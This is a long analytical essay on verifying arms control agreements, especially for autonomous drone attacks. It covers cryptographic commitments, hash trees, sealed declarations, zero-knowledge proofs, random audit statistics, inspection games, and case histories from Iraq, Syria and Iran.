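Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, almost always at sites connected with Saddam Hussein's personal security. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning about his security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

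In 1932, Britain's Admiralty warned that inspectors might find that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The great powers did agree between the world wars to limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards without inspections. In the 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for the INF Treaty, then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites, and the treaty succeeded with narrower inspections.

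The British papers and the recordings of Saddam's meetings are good evidence because the people in them were not trying to persuade the other side. The three periods that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending, since some of the governments may not have wanted a deal anyway. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must be open in principle to an agreement before it matters whether they can verify it safely.

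### Technologies with civilian uses

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. If a weapon closely resembles a civilian product, inspectors must look more closely to tell them apart. If armed forces and businesses use the technology widely, close inspection will also reveal many unrelated secrets. A nuclear fuel plant can serve a power station or a bomb programme, but it is separate from most other military activity, so states have been willing to admit inspectors. Warships share shipyards and technology with many other vessels, but monitors can recognise them from a distance.

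Vaynman and Volpe place technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widely used in a "dead zone". Of the 24 weapon technologies they studied, five have been in it for at least part of their history: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology and space technology. Only biotechnology came under an arms control agreement while it was there, and that agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.

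Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections capable of settling such questions could create "an unacceptable risk" by disclosing information about American satellites.

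The pattern fits the theory, but Vaynman and Volpe themselves categorised the technologies, and there were only five. The lack of a treaty on drones is particularly weak evidence because governments have barely tried to negotiate one. Where limits on a technology seem impossible to verify, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour instead and accept that they will discover violations only after the damage is done. The Gubrud–Altmann scheme takes this approach to drones, but the attack records still contain secrets.

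One way to protect the secrets is to give them to a neutral body that reports only whether the host complied. Coe and Vaynman point out that this would remove the trade-off in principle, but the infiltration of the teams in Iraq shows how such a body can fail. A treaty organization would be less dangerous to the host if it never held most of the secrets.

### Waiting, and opening one record at a time

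The simplest protection is to delay releasing the records. A patrol's position may be worthless to an enemy after a few weeks, so a host loses little by revealing it a year later. Delay does much less to protect facts about equipment. A video that shows how far away a drone can recognise a vehicle will remain useful to an enemy for as long as the camera is in service, which may be decades.

The host may also want to open only one record. If a single hash covers a whole month of attacks, the host has to hand over all of that month's records to prove that one is unchanged. A hash tree, which combines the hashes of individual records in pairs until one hash remains, lets the host open one record without opening the others.

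In the example below, a toy rule combines two codes by multiplying the left one by three and adding the right one. The host deposits only the top code, 442.

| Attack record | Code of the record | Code of the pair | Top code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 17 | 93 | 442 |
| **B** | 42 | 93 | 442 |
| **C** | 35 | 163 | 442 |
| **D** | 58 | 163 | 442 |

Suppose auditors ask for record C. The host supplies that record, the code of D (58) and the code of the first pair (93). The auditors calculate C's code themselves and get 35. They combine it with 58 to get 163, then combine 93 with 163 to get 442, which matches the deposit. If the host had changed the record so that its code was 36, the top code would be 445. The auditors never see records A, B or D.

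The same method can divide a single attack record into parts, which would allow the selective disclosure that Gubrud and Altmann wanted. If the command log, the camera view of the operator's hands and the intelligence about the target each had a separate code, the host could open the first two and withhold the third. But auditors need the intelligence to judge whether the operator had adequate information, so withholding it would leave that question unanswered.

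### Sealed declarations

A state may fear that its treaty declaration will give an enemy a list of targets. Glaser and Philippe (2017) noted that most states have been reluctant to declare their nuclear warheads in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, an early proposal for sealing such declarations. Philippe, Glaser and Felten worked out a version for North Korea in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*. The country would commit to a complete declaration at the start of talks but reveal it one site at a time.

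The design lays a grid over the map. At a spacing of one minute of latitude and longitude, North Korea and its surroundings have 151,200 grid points, and each has its own place in a hash tree. The country probably has only 100 to 200 sites to declare, so nearly every place in the tree holds a commitment to the statement that nothing is at that grid point. Outsiders cannot tell these commitments from the ones that declare sites. North Korea would publish only the code at the top of the tree, which its diplomats could bring to the talks on a sheet of paper.

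Each entry would also have layers, so the host could, for example, first reveal that a site is a weapons store and disclose the number of warheads only shortly before an inspection. Every entry would contain a random number from the host, which prevents others from guessing the entry's contents, and another from the inspectors, which shows that the host prepared the entry after receiving that number.

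The grid also helps inspectors test whether the declaration is complete. If the United States suspected a hidden site, it would name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to open that entry. If the entry showed a declared site, inspectors could visit it later, but if the entry was empty, they would demand a special inspection at once. North Korea would have to decide what to declare before it knew which sites the United States had found.

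The escrow slows the loss of secrets but does not prevent it, because each site revealed becomes a possible target. The monitor also gives away information when it challenges a location, because the host learns what the monitor's intelligence agencies have noticed. The host could also move weapons after making its declaration. Philippe and colleagues propose that the host promise not to, and suggest using satellites to watch for movements.

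### Devices that answer only yes or no

Inspectors sometimes need the answer to a question but not the measurements behind it. The sensors at the Soviet missile factory under the INF Treaty worked this way. So does an information barrier used to inspect nuclear warheads, which is a sealed device that measures an object, compares the result with an agreed standard and displays only a pass or a fail.

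In a joint project that began in 2007, the United Kingdom and Norway developed an information barrier, a device that took a detailed reading of radiation but showed inspectors only a coloured light. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, they swapped their real roles. Norwegians played hosts from a nuclear-armed state that was dismantling weapons, and British specialists played inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. The exercise tested the procedures under fairly realistic conditions, but cobalt is much easier to handle than a warhead, and no military secret was at stake.

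A sealed computer could do something similar with attack records. It would read the logs from the console and the weapon, then show a green light if the command came before the launch and a red light if it did not. Both governments would first have to test the computer, as Brotz describes for inspection equipment. The computer could not judge whether the operator had thought carefully. A red light could mean either a violation or a faulty clock, and inspectors would have to ask for more data to find out which.

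Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if inspectors ask enough questions. Twenty well-chosen questions can pick out one possibility from about a million, so inspectors who could ask anything might work out a drone's range or position. A treaty would have to specify the questions in advance.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Princeton researchers adapted the idea to warheads by using a physical measurement. Suppose a genuine warhead lets 30 neutrons through to one detector. The host secretly loads that detector with 70 counts beforehand, so the total is 100. It loads every other detector with whatever secret number will also bring the total to 100. Inspectors who see 100 everywhere know that the object matches but learn nothing about its shape. A fake that lets 45 neutrons through to the first detector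 would give a total of 115.

The host could cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use on a trusted warhead and which on the object under test. A host that prepared one set for a fake would have a 50 per cent chance of being caught, and after five rounds its chance of escaping detection would be about 3 per cent. The researchers tested the method on arrangements of metal cubes, not on real warheads.

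Peter Marleau, a physicist at Sandia, objected that the host has to control the detectors and the measurement, which makes the result hard for inspectors to trust. R&D World's *Overcoming the Trust Barrier in Nuclear Weapons Verification Measurements* (2017) describes his team's alternative, CONFIDANTE. A single detector sits inside a rotating cylinder with a pattern of holes on one half and the reverse pattern on the other. If identical objects stand on opposite sides of the cylinder, the peaks in radiation from one exactly fill the dips from the other, and the detector records a steady rate. Inspectors can watch this rate directly because it contains no picture of either object.

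The team tested CONFIDANTE on two identical half-spheres of plutonium dioxide, and it confirmed that they matched. It also detected when two objects were different. But the method shows only that two objects are the same, so the parties would first have to agree on one "golden" warhead that is certainly genuine. If the objects are slightly out of line, the signal can also reveal their outlines. Marleau suggests reducing the data to a single number before anyone sees them.

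Mathematical proofs can work on records in a similar way. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, propose a "Warhead Passport" that would let a state show that its warheads comply with a treaty without revealing sensitive data about them. The proof would cover only the warheads in the system, so it would not detect a hidden warhead with no passport.

A host could prove that every command in its deposited attack log came before the matching launch, without disclosing any of the times. A computer can do this quickly because it only has to compare a few numbers. Proving that a video shows a human hand pressing a button would be far harder, because the proof would have to cover every step of a program that recognises hands.

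Proofs about AI models are slow to produce for the same reason. In 2024, the developers of a system called zkLLM reported that it took up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a language model with 13 billion learned numbers. An AI chip can do the run itself in less than a second, so the proof may take about a thousand times as long. The leading models are much larger and answer huge numbers of requests. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose models, data and code. For now, a monitor could protect these with less computation by having a sample of the work re-run on isolated computers at the host's site.

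### What a stolen database would reveal

The attack times in the treaty organization's database would be valuable to a thief, although Gubrud and Altmann claim that a thief would get only gibberish. If a state usually makes 40 drone attacks a night and the database shows 400 on one night, an enemy would know that an offensive had begun, and at what hour. A steady fall in attacks over several weeks might suggest that the state was running out of missiles. If the organization also recorded which console produced each code, the thief could see which units were busy.

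This matters more when the data are recent. If inspectors collect the codes every six months, the thief learns mostly about past events. With Altmann's faster collection over a secure channel, the thief could follow a war almost in real time.

The hashes can also reveal secrets if the records are predictable. A long video contains too much random detail to guess. But suppose the host hashes a short log entry separately, so that it can reveal that entry without revealing others, and the entry contains only a time, an operator and a console. With 86,400 seconds in a day, 200 operators and 50 consoles, there are 864 million possible entries. A single graphics processor can calculate billions of hashes a second, so an enemy could try every possible entry and find the match.

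Adding a random number before hashing prevents this, as with any commitment, but every entry in a hash tree needs its own number because auditors receive the codes of neighbouring entries. Gubrud and Altmann's paper does not include this step. The random numbers require very little computation or storage, but the host has to keep them safe for as long as it may need to open the records. If it loses a number, it can no longer prove that the record is genuine, and a host with something to hide could deliberately discard one.

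Hiding the times of attacks requires more codes. If a force had 100 consoles and each sent a code every five minutes, whether or not an attack had occurred, with the true time hidden inside the hashed record, it would deposit 28,800 codes a day, totaling less than a megabyte. However, if only ten of those codes belonged to attacks, auditors who opened 300 at random would probably find none. After the agreed delay, the host would therefore have to identify the codes that belonged to attacks. Auditors could sample from that list and also open some of the remaining codes to check that they were empty.

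Another option is to adapt the escrow grid. Every day, in peace and in war, the host would deposit one top code with the organization. The code would cover every square of the map, and each square's entry would record either an attack or no attack. If a villager reported an explosion, the host would have to open the entry for that place and day, so it could no longer choose which record to match to the explosion.

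With either method, the organization would not hold the individual times, so it could no longer see at once that a launch had no matching command. Inspectors could check for this when they visit the bases, provided they leave the list of times there. A daily deposit would also give the host up to 24 hours to invent a record, so the grid would work best alongside glass boxes that the monitor trusts.

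### Software flaws that lose their value

All these methods are hardest to apply to cyber tools. A missile still works after an inspector has counted it, but an exploit (a program or technique that uses a software flaw to break into a computer) may become worthless once anyone else knows about the flaw, because the software's maker can correct it. Delaying disclosure is also a poor protection, because a flaw may stay useful for years, and a state would be willing to open its records only after somebody had discovered and corrected it.

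Keeping software flaws secret is dangerous too, because the state's own hospitals and businesses usually run the same software. The American exploit EternalBlue leaked in 2017, and attackers soon used it to spread the WannaCry program, which disrupted hospitals in Britain.

*EXTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way for states to find out which of the software flaws they keep secret are also known to other states. A flaw known to two states is less useful as a weapon, because the other state may already have protected itself, and a rival could use it too. Both states therefore have a reason to report it to the software's maker. The difficulty is comparing their lists of flaws without showing them to anyone.

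Each flaw needs a standard description, so that two states that found it separately would describe it identically. EXTRUST uses the affected product, the type of weakness and the name of the faulty function. In a first prototype, states put hashes of these descriptions on a shared blockchain. States cannot add their own random numbers to the descriptions, because the hashes of the same flaw would then no longer match. This lets an attacker guess descriptions and compare their hashes with those on the blockchain. If a program has 100,000 functions whose names the attacker knows, and there are about 500 types of weakness, the attacker has to try only about 50 million descriptions, and could do so on its own computers without the other states noticing.

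The final design uses multi-party computation, in which several computers jointly calculate a result without revealing their data to each other. As a simpler example, suppose three states hold 7, 4 and 9 flaws and want to know only the total. The first splits its 7 into random parts, such as 12, −8 and 3, keeps one part and gives one to each of the others. The other two do the same. Each state then announces the sum of the parts it holds. The three sums add up to 20, and no state has seen another's number. EXTRUST uses a more elaborate method to compare descriptions instead of adding numbers.

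The system also hides the length of each list by filling shorter lists with random entries that match nothing. When there is a match, each owner learns that at least one other state has the same flaw, but not which state. A test on five servers used a random calculation of the size needed for five states with up to 500 flaws each, rather than real lists of flaws, and took about 31 minutes. For 15 states, the estimated time is more than five hours, which would still be acceptable for a weekly comparison.

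Guessing becomes harder because a state can no longer test guesses on its own. But it could still enter a flaw it did not have, and a match would reveal that another state had it. A false entry could also push a rival into giving up an exploit that nobody else had. Reinhold and colleagues expect states to follow the rules because doing so makes them more secure, but this is a weak safeguard against a state that cares more about spying.

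EXTRUST also cannot verify most of what a treaty would need. A state can enter only its old and nearly useless flaws, and nobody else can tell that it has left out the best ones. If two experts describe the same flaw differently, the system misses the match. After a match, nothing forces either state to report the flaw or stop using it. Flaws that only one state knows about, which are usually the most valuable, stay secret by design. EXTRUST could help states that already want to reduce their stockpiles, but it could not show that any state had kept to a limit.

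A treaty might work better if it prohibited cyberattacks on certain targets, such as hospitals and power grids, instead of limiting the tools used to carry them out. The victims would then have some of the evidence in their own computer logs and could disclose it without the attacker's consent. Those logs often show what an intruder did, but they seldom prove which government was responsible.

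## Audits after the fact and the response to a violation

Even if a host deposits codes for all its attacks and can open records without exposing secrets, the treaty organization must choose which records to examine. If two auditors need a day to judge one attack, 1,000 attacks would occupy them for about four years. Random audits test how well a host usually keeps the rule. Every record has the same chance of selection, so the host cannot predict which attacks the auditors will examine. In a challenge audit, a government or the organization tests a specific accusation by asking for the record of an attack that looks suspicious.

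### What a random sample can find

Suppose a host has deposited codes for *N* attacks, *r* of which broke the rule, and the organization opens *n* records at random. C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* records from *N*. C(*N* − *r*, *n*) counts the choices that contain no violation. The chance that the sample includes at least one violation is therefore:

1 − C(*N* − *r*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

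If 100 of 1,000 attacks are audited, a single violation has a 10 per cent chance of being in the sample. For two violations, the chance of missing both is 900/1,000 × 899/999, or about 81 per cent, so the chance of including at least one is 19 per cent. That chance rises to about 41 per cent for five violations and 88 per cent for twenty.

As with rigged glass boxes, sampling detects repeated violations more reliably than a single one. To have a 95 per cent chance of including a lone violation, the organization would have to open 950 of the 1,000 records. If there were 20 violations, opening about 140 would be enough. If a sample of 100 contains no violations, the host could still have committed a few, but probably not as many as 28, because the sample would miss all 28 only about 5 per cent of the time.

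These figures assume that auditors recognise every violation they see. If they recognise only half, because a careless approval can look like a careful one, the chance of detecting at least one of five violations falls from 41 to about 23 per cent. An attack with no deposited code cannot be selected for audit, so the results apply only to declared records.

Neither side should be able to control which record is selected, so each could pick a number from 0 to 999, deposit a commitment to it, and reveal the number after both commitments have been deposited. If the host picked 613 and the organization 845, the sum would be 1,458, and the last three digits would select record 458. As with missiles under New START, the host must commit to every record before the draw.

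### When cheating pays

Whether a given chance of detection deters a host depends on what the host could gain by cheating and lose if caught. Mathematicians study this with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may cheat. Melvin Dresher of RAND, an American research institute, analysed an early example in 1962, and Rudolf Avenhaus and colleagues later applied such games to nuclear safeguards.

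Suppose a host gains *G* if its cheating goes undetected and loses *L* if it is caught, and the chance of detection is *q*. The host's average result from cheating is (1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*, so it gains on average unless *q* is at least *G*/(*G* + *L*). In the table below, each prohibited attack is worth 1 unit to the host. If auditors find any of them, the host loses all its gains and a further 8 units as a penalty. The chances of detection come from the sample of 100 records in 1,000.

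| Prohibited attacks | Chance of detection | Gain if undetected | Average result for the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 10% | 1 | +0.1 |
| **5** | 41% | 5 | −0.3 |
| **20** | 88% | 20 | −4.7 |

With these invented values, a violator gains slightly from one prohibited attack but not from five or twenty. To deter even a single attack, the organization could open more records or the parties could raise the penalty above 9 units.

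Dresher's game also deals with timing. Suppose an inspector can make one inspection in two months, and the host can cheat once and sees whether an inspection takes place. The host scores 1 for an undetected violation, −1 for a detected one and 0 for honesty. The inspector does best to inspect in the first month with probability one third and otherwise in the second. If the host cheats in the first month, it escapes detection two times in three and averages one third of a point. If it waits, there is a one-third chance that the inspection has already happened and the host can cheat safely in the second month. Otherwise it stays honest and scores 0, so its average is the same.

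In this game, the host benefits from being able to wait until the inspector has no visits left. The host loses that advantage if the organization audits stored records, because the organization chooses which records to check after all the attacks in the period are over.

### Detection goals in nuclear safeguards

A treaty must also specify how large a violation its auditors must be able to find, and how soon. For highly enriched uranium, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a threshold of 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. This is roughly the amount a state might need for one bomb. In June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* says this would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched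 it further.

The time limit depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. Inspectors should normally check highly enriched uranium every month, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). They can check material less often if it needs much more processing.

Inspectors can use these goals to work out how many items to measure. Suppose a store holds 200 cans, each with 2.5 kilograms of uranium-235. A host could obtain 25 kilograms by emptying ten cans. Inspectors who measure 41 cans at random have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the empty cans. The host could instead take a little from every can, so inspectors also need some measurements precise enough to reveal small losses.

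Nobody has agreed on an equivalent threshold for autonomous weapons. If the parties decided that 20 prohibited attacks in 1,000 were the smallest number they needed to detect, the organization would have to open 108 records for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. But a single autonomous attack on a nuclear command post could matter more than 20 attacks on trucks. The parties might therefore need separate goals for different kinds of target, and the organization might need to open every record in the most dangerous category.

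### Challenge inspections that states avoid

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has one of the strongest challenge procedures in arms control. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) distinguishes challenge inspections, which a member state requests, from regular inspections of declared sites and investigations of alleged chemical attacks. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out all three.

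A member can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop a frivolous or abusive request, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority. The host can keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. The host may also cover sensitive equipment if it makes every reasonable effort to show that what it covers is not a violation.

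No state appears to have ever requested a challenge inspection, even in Syria. The United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites in April 2018 after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one target.

This reluctance likely has several causes. The host may have time to move the evidence, and an inspection that found nothing would seem to clear the host. A challenge can also reveal what the accuser's intelligence services know and invite a challenge in return. Governments also have less confrontational options, such as asking for clarification or, after an attack, requesting an investigation of alleged use.

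Those options did not uncover everything in Syria. The country joined the convention in 2013, and its declared stockpile was then destroyed. In 2020, the OPCW blamed the government for two sarin attacks in 2017. *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (al-bab, 2021) concludes that Syria had either hidden some of its sarin or made more.

Inspectors gained better access after President Assad fell in December 2024. OPCW (2026) describes a January 2026 visit, which the two sides had earlier postponed for security reasons, to a Syrian military base that held undeclared items. In May, inspectors searching other sites with the new authorities' support reported dozens of undeclared munitions, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

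A challenge to an attack record would avoid some of these problems. The host could not remove or rewrite the evidence in the days after a request without failing the check against the deposited code. The organization could also request the suspicious record along with 100 random ones, without saying which one was suspicious, so that the host would learn less about the accuser's intelligence and the request would look less like an accusation. A challenge over an undeclared explosion would still reveal the suspicion.

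### Iran's sealed recordings

Iran agreed to a similar arrangement in 2021, under which it would keep surveillance recordings for possible release later. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the IAEA had installed cameras and other instruments that went beyond its ordinary safeguards. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in early 2021 a new Iranian law required the government to end the additional monitoring.

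The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) describes the compromise of 21 February, which allowed necessary monitoring to continue for up to three months. The equipment kept recording, but the inspectors could not see the data. Murphy's *IAEA says talks with Iran continue as monitoring deal set to expire* (2021) reports that the IAEA called this a "black-box-type system". According to the USIP, an American institute that studies conflict, Iran promised to hand over the recordings if the United States lifted sanctions and to delete them "forever" if it did not.

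Iran could therefore bargain with the recordings. It extended the arrangement by a month, then let it lapse on 24 June without telling the IAEA whether recording would continue. Four days later, its foreign ministry said it had taken "no decision" to delete the data, according to AFP's *Iran says 'no decision' taken to erase nuclear site tapes* (2021).

Inspectors also needed regular access to the equipment because it could not go more than three months without servicing, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring*. In September 2021, Iran agreed to let inspectors service the equipment and replace the storage media, which would stay in Iran under IAEA and Iranian seals.

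By then there was already a gap. In June 2021, an apparent attack, which Iran blamed on Israel, destroyed one of four cameras at a workshop in Karaj that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran removed all four cameras and showed them to inspectors, but the destroyed camera's storage device was missing. The head of the IAEA doubted that the footage was lost, according to Business Recorder, while an Iranian official quoted in Tasnim's *Official Rejects IAEA’s Account of Camera Memory at Iran’s Nuclear Site* said the attack had destroyed the device. Iran did not allow replacement cameras until December, and the IAEA could not be certain that the workshop had produced nothing in the meantime.

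In June 2022, the IAEA's governing board passed a resolution criticizing Iran, and Iran retaliated by ending the extra monitoring altogether. Inspectors removed 27 cameras, an instrument that measured enrichment and another that measured the flow of heavy water, which some reactors use. They left the equipment and recordings in Iran under seal. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) warned that, unless the monitoring resumed within three to four weeks, the existing data might no longer be enough to check Iran's declarations.

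The monitoring did not resume. In September 2022, the IAEA reported that even with complete and accurate recordings, all of Iran's own records and further inspections, inspectors would face "considerable challenges" in confirming how many centrifuges and how much heavy water Iran had. The recordings could show what the monitored workshops had made by June, but not what they made afterwards. The Cipher Brief's *Analysis of Sept 2022 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2022) adds that inspectors would have had to review about a year and a half of video.

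By September 2025, the IAEA had concluded that it could never restore its lost knowledge of Iran's centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. It is unclear whether the recordings still exist. Inspectors had sealed some of them at a research centre in Tehran and two centrifuge workshops in Isfahan. Israeli and American attacks in June 2025 hit a building at the Tehran centre and a centrifuge workshop in Isfahan.

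Those attacks also led to a much wider loss of access. Inspectors left the country, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. A September deal to restore inspections ended on 20 November, when the IAEA's board passed another resolution and Iran declared the deal void. Iran had allowed at least one visit to each undamaged facility by late February 2026, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February.

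In June 2026, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) stated that the agency could not verify the size of Iran's uranium stockpile or the number of its centrifuges. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the Bushehr power plant was the only site inspectors had visited in the quarter before the board's November meeting. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

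Iran argues that its attackers are responsible for the disruption. Its ambassador to the IAEA said that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster. Iran also wants assurances that nobody will disclose or exploit information about its programme. The United States had recently offered up to $20 million for such information, according to the Associated Press.

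Codes deposited at the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna would have exposed any tampering with the footage, even if someone had defeated the seals. But Iran could still have withheld the footage, and a bomb could have destroyed the disks. A treaty on autonomous weapons could require hosts to store encrypted copies of their attack records in a neutral country and keep the decryption keys at home. This would protect the files from destruction, but a host could still withhold or destroy the keys.

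A gap in attack records would do less lasting damage than a gap in the monitoring of centrifuge production. Centrifuges accumulate, so inspectors who miss six months of production cannot rely on their total afterwards. Each attack is a separate event, so auditors who miss a month of records could still check later attacks.

### What a year's delay means

The harm done by Altmann's delay of up to about a year depends on the violation. If a state uses a few autonomous weapons in a long, minor conflict, an audit a year later may still come before it has built up a large force of them. But if swarms of autonomous drones destroy an enemy's air defences in three days, the war may be over before the organization has collected the codes.

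Delay also changes the calculation in the inspection game. The table was based on a host losing its gains when caught, but an audit cannot reverse a battle that the host has already won. If the host keeps its gains, 20 prohibited attacks bring it an average of 20 − (0.88 × 8), or about 13 units, instead of a loss of 4.7. To deter them, the penalty would have to exceed about 23 units, compared with about 3 if the host had to give up its gains. Later audits may therefore require the threat of a harsher response.

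Investigations can take much longer than a year. The OPCW's report on the 2017 sarin attacks came out three years later. Its investigators also had to establish who was responsible, whereas an attack record would identify the operator and commander. A host could still spend months disputing the meaning of a video.

The organization could do parts of an audit early. If it collected codes daily, it could report within a day any launch that had no matching command. A falsely accused host could also open a record early if clearing itself were worth the loss of secrecy. Neither step would help much in the first hours of a war. A government whose air defences were collapsing would rely on its own sensors and might respond with autonomous weapons before anyone had confirmed a violation.

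### After detection

In a 1961 article, Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked "after detection—what?" He had already argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection may not deter a state unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains.

Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, explains that Iklé divided military responses into restorative and punitive ones. A restorative response returns the military situation to what it was before the treaty. It deters poorly, because a cheat gains if it escapes notice and may be no worse off if caught. A punitive response leaves the violator worse off than before, for example through a military build-up, but the injured states must be willing to pay for the build-up and accept the risk of an arms race.

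If one state broke a ban on autonomous weapons, a restorative response would be for its rivals to use them too. States that had kept the ban might have none ready, so even a return to equality could take years. They could prepare by continuing to develop the technology while the treaty was in force, but this would make it harder for others to believe they were complying.

Governments would probably judge for themselves whether a violation had occurred, as they do under other treaties. Iklé wanted evidence that the public would accept as authoritative and impartial. In the 1980s, the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins known as "yellow rain" in Asia, but failed to convince many friendly governments. Roberts thinks such failures damaged American credibility, but also that other governments may find it easier to argue about evidence than to punish anyone.

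Secure records would narrow these arguments, because any government given the file could check it against the deposited code. Governments could still disagree about whether the operator had exercised judgement, and many might have little reason to act. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance with nuclear rules, and East Asian states showed little in restoring Iraq's. If a dispute reached the Security Council, the United States, Russia or China could veto action against itself, and all three have armed drones.

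A host can also avoid an adverse finding by refusing to open a record. The refusal does not prove that the attack was autonomous, because the record may contain a real secret. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, or treat the refusal itself as a procedural breach. The IAEA has a similar rule. On 12 June 2025, its board found that Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared material and activities was non-compliance. It also found that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material, a weaker conclusion than that diversion had occurred.

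Letting a host withhold even a few records for security reasons would defeat random audits. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attacks broke the rule, and the host could withhold any five of the 100 records that the organization requested. The sample would contain two violations on average, and about 99 per cent of the time it would contain no more than five, so the host could withhold them all. It would be safer to let inspectors view a sensitive record on the host's premises without taking a copy, and to treat a refusal to allow this as a breach.

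One response to a violation is to withdraw the violator's own access, as the United States did under New START. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. This was a mild penalty for using nerve gas, but al-bab's *Syria's non-compliance over chemical weapons causes a dilemma* (2020) argues that the convention has no real means of enforcement because it rests on the assumption that states willing to join will also comply. Sanctions can be a stronger response. According to Roberts, Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States in the 1990s, said sanctions played an important part in winning concessions. North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

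Military force can destroy weapons, but it can also end inspections. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, the day after the board's finding. The finding did not authorise force, and the head of the IAEA said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. The attacks badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still could not account for the highly enriched uranium that it had been monitoring until the attacks.

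Kallenborn does not expect punishment after the fact to stop all use of autonomous weapons, but thinks it might deter the worst cases. A treaty could also provide for milder responses. After one confirmed violation, the organization could open 500 of the host's next 1,000 records instead of 100, which would raise the chance of finding a single further violation from 10 to 50 per cent. The host would have to cooperate, so this would work only if the host still had more to gain from staying in the treaty than from leaving.
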